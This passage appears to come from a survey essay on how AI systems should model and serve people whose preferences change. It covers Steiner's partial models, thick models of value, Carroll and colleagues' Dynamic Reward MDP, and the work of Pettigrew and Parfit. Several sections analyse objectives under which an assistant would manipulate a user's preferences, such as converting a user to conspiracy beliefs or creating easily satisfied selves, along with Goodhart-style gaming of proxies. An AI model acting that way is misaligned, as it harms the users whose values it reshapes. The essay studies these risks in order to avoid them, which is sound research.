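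Suppose the 70% is an average over two groups of equal size. After a diagnosis, people in the first group have a 95% chance of moving to the salad state, and people in the second have a 45% chance. The correct forecasts are then an 87% chance of salad for the first group and 52% for the second. The pooled forecast of 69% is right on average, but it is off by about 17 points for each person. Data from more patients would make the 70% more precise without reducing this error. To do that, the modeller would have to find out what distinguishes the two groups and include it in θ.

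There is little direct evidence about how similarly people react to the same kind of event. In the 13-week study by Li and colleagues, large shifts in several preferences followed only 17.5% of events, so an event is weak evidence that a person's preferences have changed a lot. But this figure combines many kinds of event, so it doesn't show how much people's reactions to any one kind differ.

Dietrich and List mention a well-known case in which a cause seems to have affected many people similarly. Richard Titmuss compared unpaid blood donation in Britain with paid donation in the United States, and suggested that paying people makes them lose sight of the good they are doing. This fits a model in which one motivating property crowds out another. But the two countries differ in many other ways, and national averages could differ even if payment strongly affected some donors and didn't affect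 others at all.

Many life events are also partly a matter of choice. Someone may move to the countryside because she began to prefer quiet evenings a year earlier. A model fitted to people who moved would include that earlier change in the estimated effect of moving, and would make bad predictions about someone whose employer relocated her there. Comparing people who moved with people who expected to move but did not would help, because many in the second group would have been changing in the same way beforehand.

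## Describing a person with several partial models

Apart from Bradley's avatars, every model described so far gives a person one set of preferences at a time. The models differ only in whether those preferences stay fixed, drift, switch or respond to events. Charlie Steiner, who works on AI alignment, argues in his sequence of blog posts *Reducing Goodhart* that looking for a single set is a mistake.

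### People as physical systems

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure of what people want tends to stop tracking what they want once they optimise the measure. In one of Steiner's examples, trainers rewarded dolphins for each piece of rubbish they removed from a pool, and the dolphins learned to hoard rubbish and tear it into smaller pieces. People who apply the law to AI usually assume that a person has true values V and that the system learns an approximation U. If the system optimises U hard enough, it finds situations that score well on U and badly on V. Since no approximation is perfect, learning human values looks hopeless on this view.

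Steiner replies that people have no V. A person is a physical system, and anyone who wants to infer values from it must first decide what counts as part of the person, what to do when she contradicts herself, and how to extend her preferences to new situations. Different decisions give different values. Two observers can agree on all the facts about a reluctant addict while one describes the addict as wanting heroin and the other as not wanting it.

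One could object that this only shows that V is hard to find. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone does not separate reward from error, but information about the brain might. In *Goodhart: Endgame*, the last post in the sequence, Steiner suggests that even the exact state of a person's brain is compatible with different conclusions about what they want. Steiner does not prove this, so neuroscience might still find a V.

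On this view, a preference belongs to a model of a person, and people use different models for different purposes. "I like dancing" relies on a model that divides the day into activities such as eating, taking the bus and dancing. "I like the taste of sugar" relies on a model of sensations that last a few seconds. Steiner compares such models to the ideal gas law, which is useful within a certain range and is not meant to be fundamental.

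### Competent preferences

If preferences exist only in models, a modeller needs some way to tell good models from bad ones. Steiner's first attempt is the "competent preference". A preference is competent if treating the person as an agent who has it helps to predict her across a wide range of situations. Steiner suggests measuring this as

competence = bits of predictive usefulness − bits of model complexity

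This example assumes that stating any one preference about Ana's lunches takes 10 bits. Recording her choices takes one bit per lunch if each is predicted at 50%. Over the first 50 days, "she picks salad 90% of the time" saves 27 bits, so its competence is 27 − 10 = 17. Over the next 50, "she picks burgers 80% of the time" saves 14 bits, so its competence is 4. The slight preference for salad inferred by fitting the fixed-agent model to the whole record saves less than one bit in 100 days, so its competence is about −9. A modeller using this measure would therefore reject the preference that Ana never had, provided they also try shorter periods.

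Steiner finds several problems with the idea. The most accurate compact model of a person may not mention preferences, so the modeller has to search only "agent-shaped" models, a term for which Steiner has no exact definition. Competence also measures how useful a preference is to a predictor rather than how much it matters to the person, who may be perfectly consistent about bananas but confused about what she owes her parents.

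The most serious problem is that some bad behaviour doesn't violate any competent preference. For example, an AI system might settle every evenly balanced moral question by choosing whichever answer leads to more paperclips. People are divided on each question, so no single decision goes against a preference that predicts them well, but they object to the way the system decides.

### Choosing a model by how people want to be modelled

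People also have preferences about how others interpret them, which Steiner calls meta-preferences. A smoker may be easy to predict as someone who wants cigarettes, yet want anyone modelling her to treat the cigarettes as an addiction. Steiner proposes that such wishes should help to determine which models a system uses. Steiner's *New year, new research agenda post* sketches a procedure, assuming unlimited computing power:

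1. Produce a huge variety of predictive models of the world, each of which includes some claim about what the person values.
2. Score the models by a set of starting rules. The rules might reward accuracy and penalise complexity, and favour models that find something valuable in scenes people have labelled as good.
3. Combine the models' ratings of possible plans, perhaps cautiously where they disagree.
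4. Find the inferred preferences that concern modelling itself, adjust the rules slightly to follow them, and repeat.

This is circular, because the system infers how people want to be modelled using a model they have not yet approved. Steiner acknowledges this but considers it acceptable, because any interpretation of a person has to start from some model, and people may want an AI to reason about them in a particular way without a deeper justification.

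The starting rules can still decide the outcome, because the system can end up confirming whichever rules it started with. If the rules give weight to what the smoker tells her friends, the system learns that she disowns her craving and gives even more weight to such statements. If the rules count only what she buys, her statements have little effect and cigarettes remain among her values.

It is also unclear what counts as a meta-preference. Steiner's *Meta-Preferences Are Weird* lists three things that "she wants to quit" could mean when said of a smoker: she would take a pill that stopped her smoking, she has certain emotions and ways of talking about it, or she would edit an AI's code so that it did not count smoking as a real preference. A smoker might meet one of these tests and fail another. Acting on meta-preferences also changes them. Steiner compares this process to water running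 downhill. The water may collect in a nearby lake, where the person is still recognisable and has slightly more consistent preferences, or flow all the way to the ocean, where many people lose what made them different from one another.

### Preferences built from values

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also reject the single objective, but they think a person's preferences are based on her values and reasons, whereas Steiner would regard any list of her values as one more model. "Better" is a thin concept, because calling an option better doesn't explain why it is. People decide which option is better by applying thicker concepts, such as health, beauty or honesty, which both describe and evaluate.

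One proposal is to model a decision in three stages. First, the person evaluates each option separately by each relevant value. Then she commensurates the values, or weighs them against each other in a way that suits the context, as far as she can. Finally, she decides using whatever ranking results. When buying groceries, she can usually trade quality against cost, so a single score for each option works well. In other choices, the second stage leaves some options unranked relative to each other.

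The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* gives an example from Joseph Raz, in which a person could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist, and neither career seems better. If the two were equal, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one, but it does not seem to be. *The possibility of parity* (Chang, 2002) uses the same kind of argument to propose a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal, called "on a par". A defender of utility functions can reply that the person is merely unsure which career is better, and that a small improvement wouldn't remove that uncertainty.

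Expected utility theory requires complete preferences, and its defenders argue that people with incomplete preferences can be exploited. For example, someone with no preference between the two careers might swap law for music, and later swap music for a slightly worse job in law. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer that she can avoid this without a complete ranking if she remembers which options she has turned down and never accepts one that is worse than any of them.

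They conclude that an AI system should meet the standards of its social role instead of matching a person's preferences. They argue that reinforcement learning from human feedback often works this way already, since raters usually judge whether an answer is helpful or truthful, not whether it serves their own lives. A good general-purpose assistant admits uncertainty about what a person wants, does not pretend to know which of two incomparable options is better, respects the person's values while allowing them to change, and considers other people. A developer can keep this standard fixed while the user's preferences change.

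### A lawyer who joins an orchestra

Suppose Nadia has practised law for twelve years. She accepts extra work when it pays more than $60 an hour and otherwise turns it down. At 38 she considers a job as a clarinettist that pays $50,000 less a year and takes 500 fewer hours. At $60 an hour, the free time is worth $30,000, so a model that fits one objective to her past choices predicts that she will stay in law.

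When she leaves her job to play music, the modeller can conclude that she made a mistake, that playing music was always worth at least $20,000 a year to her, or that her reward function changed. All three explanations fit her choice, but they lead to different advice. If she made a mistake, an assistant should help her return. If music was always worth that much to her, she should probably have left sooner. If her tastes changed, the assistant should support the new career, without knowing how long the new tastes will last.

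A modeller with several partial models would start from narrower questions:

| Partial model | Evidence from before the move | Prediction for the orchestra years | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household finances | Always kept six months' expenses in savings | Will cut spending before using up her savings | Whether a lower income is worth it |
| Working days | Prepared thoroughly and covered for absent colleagues | Will do the same in the orchestra | Which profession to choose |
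| Life as a whole | Practised every evening and called the law "a detour" | Will put up with setbacks in order to play well | How much income she would give up |

Her resignation doesn't contradict the models of her finances and her working days, so the assistant can keep using both while it revises its model of her life as a whole. With a single objective, it would have to reconsider everything at once, unless the modeller had divided that objective into parts. The predictions could still be wrong, since someone who is careful with a large salary may be less careful with a small one, but a few months of bank statements would show the error.

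After a year, her old firm offers to take her back with a $5,000 raise. An assistant with one objective would add the raise to the firm's score and recommend whichever job scores higher. With partial models, the model of her finances supports returning to the firm, while the model of how she describes her life supports staying with the orchestra. A good assistant in Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' sense would work out how long her savings will last and which options each choice would rule out, then leave the decision to her. Following Steiner, it would also ask how she wants her move to be understood. Her evenings of practice are weaker evidence of what she wants now if she sees the move as an escape from exhaustion than if she sees it as pursuing what she always cared about.

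With the three-stage model, we can also ask which stage changed. Nadia may have evaluated orchestral life differently after a summer in an orchestra, or she may have evaluated it as before but given income less weight. New facts about the orchestra could reverse the first kind of change but might not affect the second. Her choices alone would not show which change occurred, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that decisions may reveal too little about the values behind them. They suggest also using what language models have learned about evaluative words.

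### Does combining the models restore a single objective?

An assistant that has to act needs a way to combine models that disagree. Steiner imagines ten models of someone's taste in food. Nine rate a strange meal at 2 out of 10, and the tenth rates it at 1,000. The average is 101.8, so a system that averages will serve the strange meal instead of one that all ten models rate at 7. Averaging would make sense if one of the models were true and nobody knew which. Steiner thinks none of them is true, so a system may use a more cautious rule, such as judging each meal by its lowest rating, and avoid situations in which the models disagree.

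A cautious rule still ranks the meals. The researcher Stuart Armstrong starts with similar materials but combines them into one objective. *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* explains that his plan collects simple comparisons, each tied to the mental model the person was using, and aggregates them into a utility function over histories of the world.

The objection is empty in one sense, because any behaviour maximises some utility function over histories. *Why Not Subagents?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the stronger argument that a committee of agents with different utility functions would make contracts that complete its preferences. Suppose Nadia has a cautious side and a musical side, and either can veto a move. Both prefer a well-paid law job to a badly paid one, but the cautious side ranks the orchestra last and the musical side ranks it first. She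 is equally likely to start in the badly paid law job, with an offer from the orchestra, or in the orchestra, with an offer of the well-paid law job. The cautious side would veto the first move and the musical side would veto the second, so she has a 50% chance of ending up in the badly paid law job and a 50% chance of ending up in the orchestra.

Now suppose the two sides toss a coin in advance and the loser gives up its veto. If the cautious side loses, Nadia ends up in the orchestra. If the musical side loses, she ends up in one of the two law jobs, with equal chances. Overall, the orchestra still has a 50% chance, but each law job now has 25%. Both sides prefer this, and after the toss Nadia has a complete ranking.

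The bargain works only if the right offers are likely enough. If law firms never rehire musicians, the coin toss raises the chance of the orchestra to 75% and leaves a 25% chance of the badly paid job, and the cautious side would refuse those odds. Many large choices in life are similarly hard to reverse. It is also doubtful that a person contains parties who can make and keep such a contract.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see a practical danger in combining scores from different contexts. Suppose an assistant has a separate score for each context and maximises the total. If it earns 9 points an hour planning holidays and 6 discussing careers, it can raise its total by steering Nadia towards holidays. They suggest that an AI system should compare two outcomes only when both involve the same sequence of contexts. It would then have no reason to prefer one topic to another, although they say it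 is unclear how to build such a system at scale.

### Testing and optimising looser models

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues concede that any representation of preferences has to balance how much it can express against how much structure it has and how easily a computer can use it. Several partial models are harder to optimise together than one compact reward function. The modeller can also excuse any failed prediction by saying the model was used outside its range, so a fair test requires stating each model's range in advance. If the model of Nadia's finances is meant to cover any job she might hold, reckless spending while she works for the orchestra counts against it.

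Steiner would accept weaker optimisation to stay in situations where the models agree. A commenter on *Goodhart: Endgame* objected that sometimes every option is unfamiliar, because the future differs from the past. Nadia faces a mild version of this problem. Nothing in her record resembles a year in an orchestra, so a system that avoided unfamiliar situations might advise her never to change career.

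Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone affected by role standards to negotiate them, but *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) warns that if the parties hold harmful values, the negotiation may endorse those values. It would instead set a minimum standard that no negotiation could lower.

### Later work

Steiner's procedure remains a sketch, and its unsolved problems include how to find agent-shaped models and how to translate preferences between models that divide the world differently. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' criticism has been more influential. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) adopts it and adds that developers fix the training signal when they collect the data, so a deployed model pursues a "static snapshot of preferences" while its users change.

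In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) develop the positive side of the proposal as "thick models of value", which record why someone holds a value and how it relates to others. They observe that a preference ranking doesn't show whether someone who puts her career before her relationships is ambitious or under pressure from others. To distinguish growth from drift, they suggest asking whether a new value improves on an old one by the person's own standards. The new value might correct an error or omission, or settle a conflict. For example, respect for the listener can explain when to be honest and when to be tactful. One existing method uses a language model to interview people about what they pay attention to when making a difficult choice. Edelman and colleagues describe the approach as mostly theoretical so far, with few implementations.

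*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a more testable method, which learns several values separately, along with the weights that combine them. The method combines the values in a weighted sum, so each trades off against every other at a constant rate, much as in a single reward function. The paper leaves context-dependent weights for future work. Without them, the method could not represent someone who trades money against time in her job but cannot say what her music is worth.

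## Choosing which of a person's successive preferences to serve

Suppose an assistant knows exactly what Nadia wants today and how each of its possible actions would change what she wants later. Nadia the lawyer, Nadia the musician and whoever she becomes next may still want different things from it, and its knowledge doesn't settle which of them to serve.

Carroll and colleagues study this situation with the Dynamic Reward MDP, in which each cognitive state θ has its own reward function R_θ and the system's actions can change θ. They assume the designer knows every reward function and transition probability.

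### When a person's selves disagree

In an ordinary Markov decision process, the best policy is the one with the highest expected total reward. In a Dynamic Reward MDP, each cognitive state θ has its own best policy, which maximises

E[ R_θ(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R_θ(s₁, a₁, s₂) + … ], summed over H steps

Every step is evaluated with the same θ, including steps at which the person is in a different cognitive state. People often have opinions about what they would want in another state. For example, a sober person can object to what she would ask for when drunk.

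A problem is normatively ambiguous if no policy is best according to every cognitive state the person could reach. These states can score actions very differently without creating ambiguity, as long as they share at least one best policy.

In Carroll and colleagues' main example, a system repeatedly chooses whether to show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Whatever his outlook was before, he is a believer after the system shows him the theories and has his original outlook after it leaves him alone.

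| Who is judging | Showing conspiracy theories | Leaving Bob alone |
|---|---|---|
| Original Bob | −100 | 10 |
| Bob as a believer | 100 | −100 |

The original Bob never wants to see this content, even at times when he would believe it, but once he is a believer he always wants to see it, even at times when he would have stopped believing. No policy can satisfy both preferences, so it is ambiguous which one to serve.

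The numbers alone don't justify siding with the original Bob, as most people would. Carroll and colleagues use the same numbers in an example about Diana, who is lying tired on the sofa with her phone and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise. Once she has energy, she wants the nudges, even for times when she will be tired and object to them. Many people would side with the energetic Diana. A rule based only on the mathematical structure has to treat both cases alike, so it can't side with both the original Bob and the energetic Diana.

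The model doesn't record that the conspiracy theories are false or that exercise is healthy. Carroll and colleagues accept that their argument depends partly on such omissions, but they doubt that designers could ever find out and write down everything relevant, especially for a system that influences people's hobbies, travel and politics at once.

### Four standpoints

To get a single best policy, a designer has to choose an objective U(ξ), which assigns a number to each trajectory ξ. A trajectory is the full record of states, cognitive states and actions. Four of the objectives that Carroll and colleagues compare differ only in which preferences they use to evaluate each step. The table applies these four to Bob over ten steps, starting from his original outlook.

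| Objective | Formula for U(ξ) | Never showing the content | Always showing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Σ R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) | 100 | 800 |
| Initial | Σ R_θ₀(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) | 100 | −1,000 |
| Final | Σ R_θ_H(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) | 100 | 1,000 |
| Privileged, with the original Bob as θ* | Σ R_θ*(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) | 100 | −1,000 |
| Privileged, with the believer as θ* | Σ R_θ*(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) | −1,000 | 1,000 |

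The real-time objective scores each step by the preferences Bob has at that moment. Over ten steps, the first exposure scores −100 because the original Bob judges it, and the other nine score 100 each because he is by then a believer, for a total of 800. Over two steps, the exposures would total 0, against 20 for leaving him alone, so the system starts converting him only when there are at least three steps.

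This objective is attractive because the person living through a moment seems best placed to judge it. But it adds up the scores of different selves as if they were on the same scale. A defender might say that if the original Bob really dreads becoming a believer, he should score the first exposure at −1,000 instead of −100. But the believer could respond by raising his own scores, and the two could keep escalating forever.

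The real-time objective can favour influencing a person even if she would rather be left alone both before and after the influence. Suppose a woman initially scores being left alone at 5 and being influenced at 0, and after the influence scores them at 25 and 20. Leaving her alone for ten steps gives a total of 50. Influencing her for nine steps and leaving her alone on the tenth gives 0 + 8 · 20 + 25 = 185. Someone who thinks that only felt satisfaction matters could accept this result. Carroll and colleagues think the system should respect a judgment on which all her selves agree.

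The initial objective uses the preferences Bob has when the system starts. This protects the original Bob, but if he is already a believer at that point, the system keeps him a believer. If he lost his belief by chance, the system would try to restore it. Retraining the system later might not help, because Bob the believer would ask it to keep him that way.

Early preferences can also be a poor guide even when nobody has manipulated anyone. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) describes Erik, whose pension scheme offers him a trip to a theme park when he is ninety if he pays an extra £50 this month. He would love the rides now but probably won't then. An assistant that judged the trip by his present tastes would pay the £50.

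The final objective relies on hindsight. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) also uses hindsight to measure "reflective endorsement", or how far a person still supports what happened when she looks back from her last preference state. The paper argues that people may later regret what satisfied them at the time and endorse what felt burdensome. It also notes that the result depends on when the person is asked, and mentions requiring endorsement over a period as an alternative.

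Judging outcomes in hindsight gives the system even more reason to convert Bob than the real-time objective does, because the original Bob's objection no longer counts. With a single step, showing him the content scores 100 and leaving him alone scores 10. Pettigrew's work on nudges discusses a similar worry from L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein, that people may approve of a nudge afterwards only because it changed their values.

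People's later approval of a choice can be a poor guide to whether they should make it, even when nobody has manipulated their preferences. In an example from Pettigrew, Deborah wants a baby but has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty, but if she waits three months there is no such risk. She knows that she would come to love whichever child she had and would not wish for a different one. She will therefore be glad if she conceives now, but that is hardly a reason not to wait.

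The privileged objective uses one chosen set of preferences, θ*, throughout. An example is coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that AI should pursue what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were. The proposal concerns humanity as a whole, but the idea also applies to one person. The idealised Bob would presumably see through conspiracy theories. But nobody can ask him what he wants, because no real person ever reaches that cognitive state. A designer who tries to work out his answer has to decide which of Bob's changes count as improvements, and the formula doesn't help with that decision.

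Carroll and colleagues argue that existing methods already reflect one of these standpoints, even though their designers did not choose it. Recommender systems trained on clicks come closest to the real-time objective, since each click reflects the user's state at that moment. Learning a reward model once and then optimising it resembles the initial objective. Raters who compare complete answers judge them after reading, which resembles the final objective. These matches are loose, and real training data mixes many people in many cognitive states.

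### The reluctant poet

Serving someone's first preferences can make their later selves miserable. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing this ambition. His assistant could motivate him to, but once he lives as a poet, he dislikes it.

Under the initial objective, the assistant gets him writing and never stops encouraging him. By his own judgment as a poet, each step scores −10, so 100 steps score −1,000. The assistant would do the same if each step scored −10,000, because its objective ignores the poet's judgment. There is therefore no limit to how unhappy this objective could make him.

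The assistant's success also makes Derek lose his desire to write poetry, which is the preference the assistant keeps serving. A privileged objective has the same effect if the designer chooses Derek's ambition as θ*.

Under the real-time objective, the best policy is to leave Derek alone. Under the final objective, the best policy keeps him writing until the last step and then lets him stop. His old ambition then returns, and he approves of the years of writing that he hated at the time. A system that serves a person's final preferences therefore has a reason to choose what those preferences will be.

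Not everyone will think the initial objective fails here. Some people knowingly accept unhappiness for their art, and Derek said he would. Carroll and colleagues rate the policy undesirable but invite readers to disagree.

### Adding preferences to the state

A modeller might try to avoid choosing between a person's successive preferences by treating them as part of the state, as one can with hunger. The state would become the pair (s, θ), where s is the situation and θ is the person's current preferences, and a single fixed reward function would score actions in it. Exposing Bob to conspiracy theories would then have one score when he is sceptical and another when he believes them.

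But the modeller still has to choose those scores. If each pair gets the score that the person in cognitive state θ would give it, the sum over time is the real-time objective, and the system converts Bob. The modeller must also choose whether to score each action by Bob's preferences in θₜ or in θₜ₊₁, since the action moves him from one to the other and he may judge it differently in each. Enlarging the state doesn't settle which preferences to serve unless the modeller specifies how θ should affect the scores.

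Any of the other objectives can also be written as a single reward function. Carroll and colleagues prove this by including the whole history in the state and setting the reward to 0 at every step but the last, where it is U(ξ). This works whether U reflects the preferences of the first Bob, the last one or an idealised one, so, like utility over whole histories, it doesn't help us choose between them.

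### Static and dynamic alignment

The phrase "do what the person wants" is ambiguous in a related way. It can mean pursuing what she wanted when developers trained the system, which is called static alignment and corresponds to the initial objective, or pursuing whatever she wants now, which is called dynamic alignment.

Dynamic alignment does not require the real-time objective. A real-time planner counts the satisfaction of the selves it could create, which is why it converts Bob to believing conspiracy theories. A dynamic system could instead plan entirely by his current preferences and make a new plan whenever they change. It would not try to convert the original Bob, but if he came to believe conspiracy theories through a friend, it would start showing them to him.

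Parfit's "present-aim theory" similarly holds that a rational person acts on the aims she has now. Someone who does this can repeatedly take up and abandon the same project. For example, a dynamic assistant would encourage Derek to write, let him give up once he disliked it, and encourage him again when his ambition returned.

An AI system that follows a person's current preferences has a reason to accept correction, because a request to stop is part of what she now wants, whereas a system with fixed goals has no such reason once her wishes differ from those goals. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* points out that learning only from past preferences gives all the weight to past selves and none to future ones. In its model, stronger anchoring to the past made the population worse off, although faster updating could offset some of the harm.

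Static alignment is safer when the person had good reason to fear the change. Someone with a history of paranoia may want her assistant to keep to the instructions she gave when she was well. Developers can't easily check which kind of system they have built, because both kinds behave identically until someone's preferences change.

Neither kind suits a person whose preferences are still forming. Keswani and colleagues suggest that developers keep showing such people new cases and align the system with the preferences they eventually settle on. Other people want their preferences to change. In an example of Pettigrew's, Giang values seriousness in everything but would like to care a little more about frivolity, and could come to do so by spending time with a friend who does. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their framework can represent such a wish only indirectly, because it scores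 actions rather than changes from one cognitive state to another.

### Parfit on past desires

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit discusses someone who wanted for years to be a poet and no longer does. Most people think he has no reason to write poems now just because he used to want to. But many of them think he should save for a retirement he doesn't yet care about.

Parfit uses this contrast to argue against the view that a rational person gives equal weight to all the desires of her life. The usual defence of that view is that the timing of a desire doesn't matter, but then the old wish to be a poet should still count. If timing does matter, it is no longer obvious that future desires should count as much as present ones.

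An assistant can limit the weight it gives to past desires by looking at their content. Parfit observes that some desires are conditional on their own persistence. A person who plans to swim this evening usually wants to do so only if she still feels like it then. Other desires have no such condition, and someone may want her savings to go to a certain charity whatever she thinks later. Asking which kind of desire an instruction expresses helps the assistant work out how far the person meant to bind her later self, but not whether she had the right to do so.

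Parfit also doubted that anyone can judge a life from outside time, since people always make judgments at a particular moment. An AI system that tried to serve a person's whole life would need such a judgment, or a substitute for one.

### Choices that change the chooser

Krister Bykvist's *Prudence for Changing Selves* (2006) considers choices that shape the preferences we use to judge them. In one example, whether you marry or stay single, you will wish you had done the other. In an example of Pettigrew's, Cheragh faces the same problem in deciding whether to write a novel. Writing it would raise her literary standards so much that she would think it hadn't been worth writing. If she doesn't write it, she will keep her present standards and know that the novel would have met them.

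Bykvist proposes comparing how each possible future self would rate the life she actually leads, ignoring how she would rate the alternative. Suppose that if Cheragh writes the novel, she will rate her life 5 out of 10 and think that not writing it would have been a 6. If she doesn't write it, she will rate her life 3 and think that writing it would have been a 7. She will have regrets either way, but on Bykvist's view she should write the novel, because 5 is higher than 3.

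This approach doesn't let the present self alone decide, but it requires Cheragh to trust the judgment of each self she might become. Carroll and colleagues object that such trust is questionable if that self may have been manipulated. Bob the believer, for example, may have been manipulated, yet he is delighted with what he sees.

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), L. A. Paul argues that we sometimes can't compare the outcomes of a choice before making it. Becoming a parent, for example, teaches people what being a parent is like for them, which they could not have known beforehand. It may also change what they care about most. Someone deciding whether to have a child therefore can't assign a value to that outcome by imagining it. Paul suggests that they ask instead whether they want to discover who they would become.

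Pettigrew replies that uncertainty about one's future values can go into an expected-utility calculation like any other uncertainty. Suppose a woman is deciding whether to have a child. If three-quarters of parents who resemble her rate parenthood at 8 and the rest rate it at 2, its expected value to her is 6.5. Paul objects that a person who decides by statistics about strangers isn't deciding authentically. That objection has less force for an assistant, which wouldn't have imagined her experience from the inside anyway. But *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* warns that an assistant that avoids everything whose value it can't predict may steer people away from the experiences through which they grow.

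### Pettigrew's weighted average

Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves I* briefly describes a person as a group of past, present and future selves with different values. Pettigrew proposes that the person choose by a weighted average of these selves' utilities.

One of Pettigrew's examples is Aneri, who can train for the police or work as a conservation officer. She values conformity slightly more than self-direction, so conservation work would suit her as she is now and police work would frustrate her. But police training would probably make her value conformity more, and she would then fit police work very slightly better than she now fits conservation work. The scores and weights below are illustrative and assume that as a teenager she dreamed of joining the police.

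| Self | Weight | Police | Conservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past Aneri | 0.2 | 9 | 4 |
| Present Aneri | 0.5 | 3 | 8 |
| The future Aneri that the job would produce | 0.3 | 9 | 8 |
| Weighted average | | 6.0 | 7.2 |

With these weights, she should choose conservation. If the future self has a weight of 0.8 and the other two have 0.1 each, the averages are 8.4 for the police and 7.6 for conservation, so she should join the police.

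The calculation can also include her doubts about whether she will change. Suppose there is a 60% chance that training changes her values and a 40% chance that she goes on rating police work at 3. Her future self's expected score for the police is then 6.6 instead of 9. Even with a weight of 0.8 on the future, the police average falls to 5.9 and conservation scores higher. The police would score higher only if the chance of a change were above 83%.

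The weights therefore matter a great deal, and Pettigrew finds few strict rules for setting them. A self may deserve more weight if it shares more of the present self's memories and beliefs, or has similar values. A past self may deserve some weight if the present one benefits from its sacrifices. Two reasonable people could weigh these considerations differently and give Aneri opposite advice.

The average also requires the selves' scores to be on a common scale. If we double the scores of the future Aneri who joins the police, her preferences stay the same, so we couldn't tell from her choices that the original scores were the right ones. But the police average in the table rises from 6.0 to 8.7 and overtakes conservation. Pettigrew considers several ways to put selves on one scale, such as setting each self's worst outcome at 0 and best at 1. Each adds an assumption about how much one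 self's satisfaction counts relative to another's.

Carroll and colleagues consider Pettigrew's proposal a significant step forward but raise two other difficulties. First, someone who resets the weights at every decision may start plans and then abandon them. Second, a person's present utilities may already reflect her concern for her future selves, in which case a separate weight counts that concern twice. The original Bob's −100, for instance, presumably already includes how much he thinks being a happy believer would be worth.

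### Sharing satisfaction among selves

Averaging across a person's successive selves can leave one self with almost nothing if the others do well enough. People who share resources often want a fairer division, and *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time* (Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith, 2024) applies that idea to AI systems that make many decisions in a row. A system that can't satisfy everyone with one decision can satisfy different people at different times.

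In one thought experiment, an assistant books restaurants for five friends with different tastes. After every ten dinners, it counts how often each friend has had their preferred kind of food so far. Its score is the product of all these counts. This product is called Nash welfare, applied here as if each friend at each check were a separate individual.

For example, two friends might have 20 dinners together, with checks after the 10th and the 20th. If they alternate who gets their preferred dinner, each has had 5 at the first check and 10 at the second, so the score is 5 · 5 · 10 · 10 = 2,500. If one friend gets the first ten dinners and the other gets the last ten, both still end with 10, but the second friend had none at the first check, so the score is 0. The product thus rewards fairness along the way as well as at the end.

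A planner could apply the same rule to one person. Suppose she has 100 hours of free time to divide between what she wants at 30 and what she will want at 60, and each hour brings one unit of satisfaction. Every division gives the same total satisfaction, but multiplying the two selves' satisfaction gives 2,500 for a 50–50 split and 900 for a 90–10 split. Maximizing the product therefore leaves hours for the older self even if the younger one would use nearly all of them.

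However, the analogy with friends is flawed because a person's decision affects which later selves will exist. Friends exist wherever they eat, and one who doesn't get their choice of restaurant tonight can choose next week. If Aneri joins the police, the conservation officer she might have been never exists and cannot be compensated later. It is also unclear whether a self that never exists has any claim to have its preferences served.

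When a decision affects which selves will exist, the planner can also raise the score by creating selves who are easy to please. If the assistant could give the 60-year-old tastes that bring two units of satisfaction per hour, the even split would score 50 · 100 = 5,000 instead of 2,500. Klassen and colleagues point out a similar danger for groups. Less varied preferences may be easier to satisfy, so an AI system may have a reason to manipulate people. Objectives designed to limit such influence involve other trade-offs.

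### Binding a later self

People sometimes try to decide in advance which of their preferences will be served. In Carroll and colleagues' opening example, a user with health problems asks her assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore those instructions and order fast food.

The case for holding her to the commitment is that she foresaw this request and told the assistant how to respond. If the assistant gives in, her instruction fails in the only situation it was meant for. People who know their weaknesses already ask friends to enforce their rules, and an assistant could be more dependable than a friend. Being able to bind oneself is also a kind of freedom, since without it a person can make only plans that they will still want to follow in every later mood.

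The case for respecting a person's present choice over her earlier commitment is that she is the one asking now, and she will live with the consequences of a refusal. She may know something she didn't know earlier, such as that her doctor has lifted a restriction. If the commitment was a mistake, only her present self can correct it. An assistant that overrules an adult for her own good could also do so when its judgment is worse than hers.

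How long the new preference lasts can help distinguish a craving from a change of mind. If she wants the fast food only while she is hungry, and endorses the rule both before and after, the assistant could drop the rule only after a one-day delay that she approved in advance. The delay gives the craving time to pass and still lets her change her mind.

A delay doesn't help when the later preference lasts. Parfit describes a young Russian nobleman with socialist ideals who will inherit large estates in several years. He signs a document that gives the land to the peasants and that only his wife can revoke. He makes her promise never to revoke it, even if he loses his ideals and begs her to. In middle age he does both. Pettigrew's Fernando faces a milder version of the choice. He can make a binding pledge to give a tenth of his pension to charity, but he knows that once he retires he will prefer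 to give the money to his children.

The nobleman feared that he might change and Fernando knows that he will, but neither later self is ignorant or acting on impulse. The nobleman's wife has to decide whether her promise to the young man outweighs the wishes of the man in front of her. AI companions that people use for years will have to make similar decisions. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (2025) describes an open dilemma between satisfying a user's immediate preferences and challenging them for the sake of the person she will be later.

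## When a system can change the preferences it serves

An AI companion that talks to its user every day may help cause the preference changes it has to respond to, unlike the nobleman's wife, who did nothing to cause the change in her husband.

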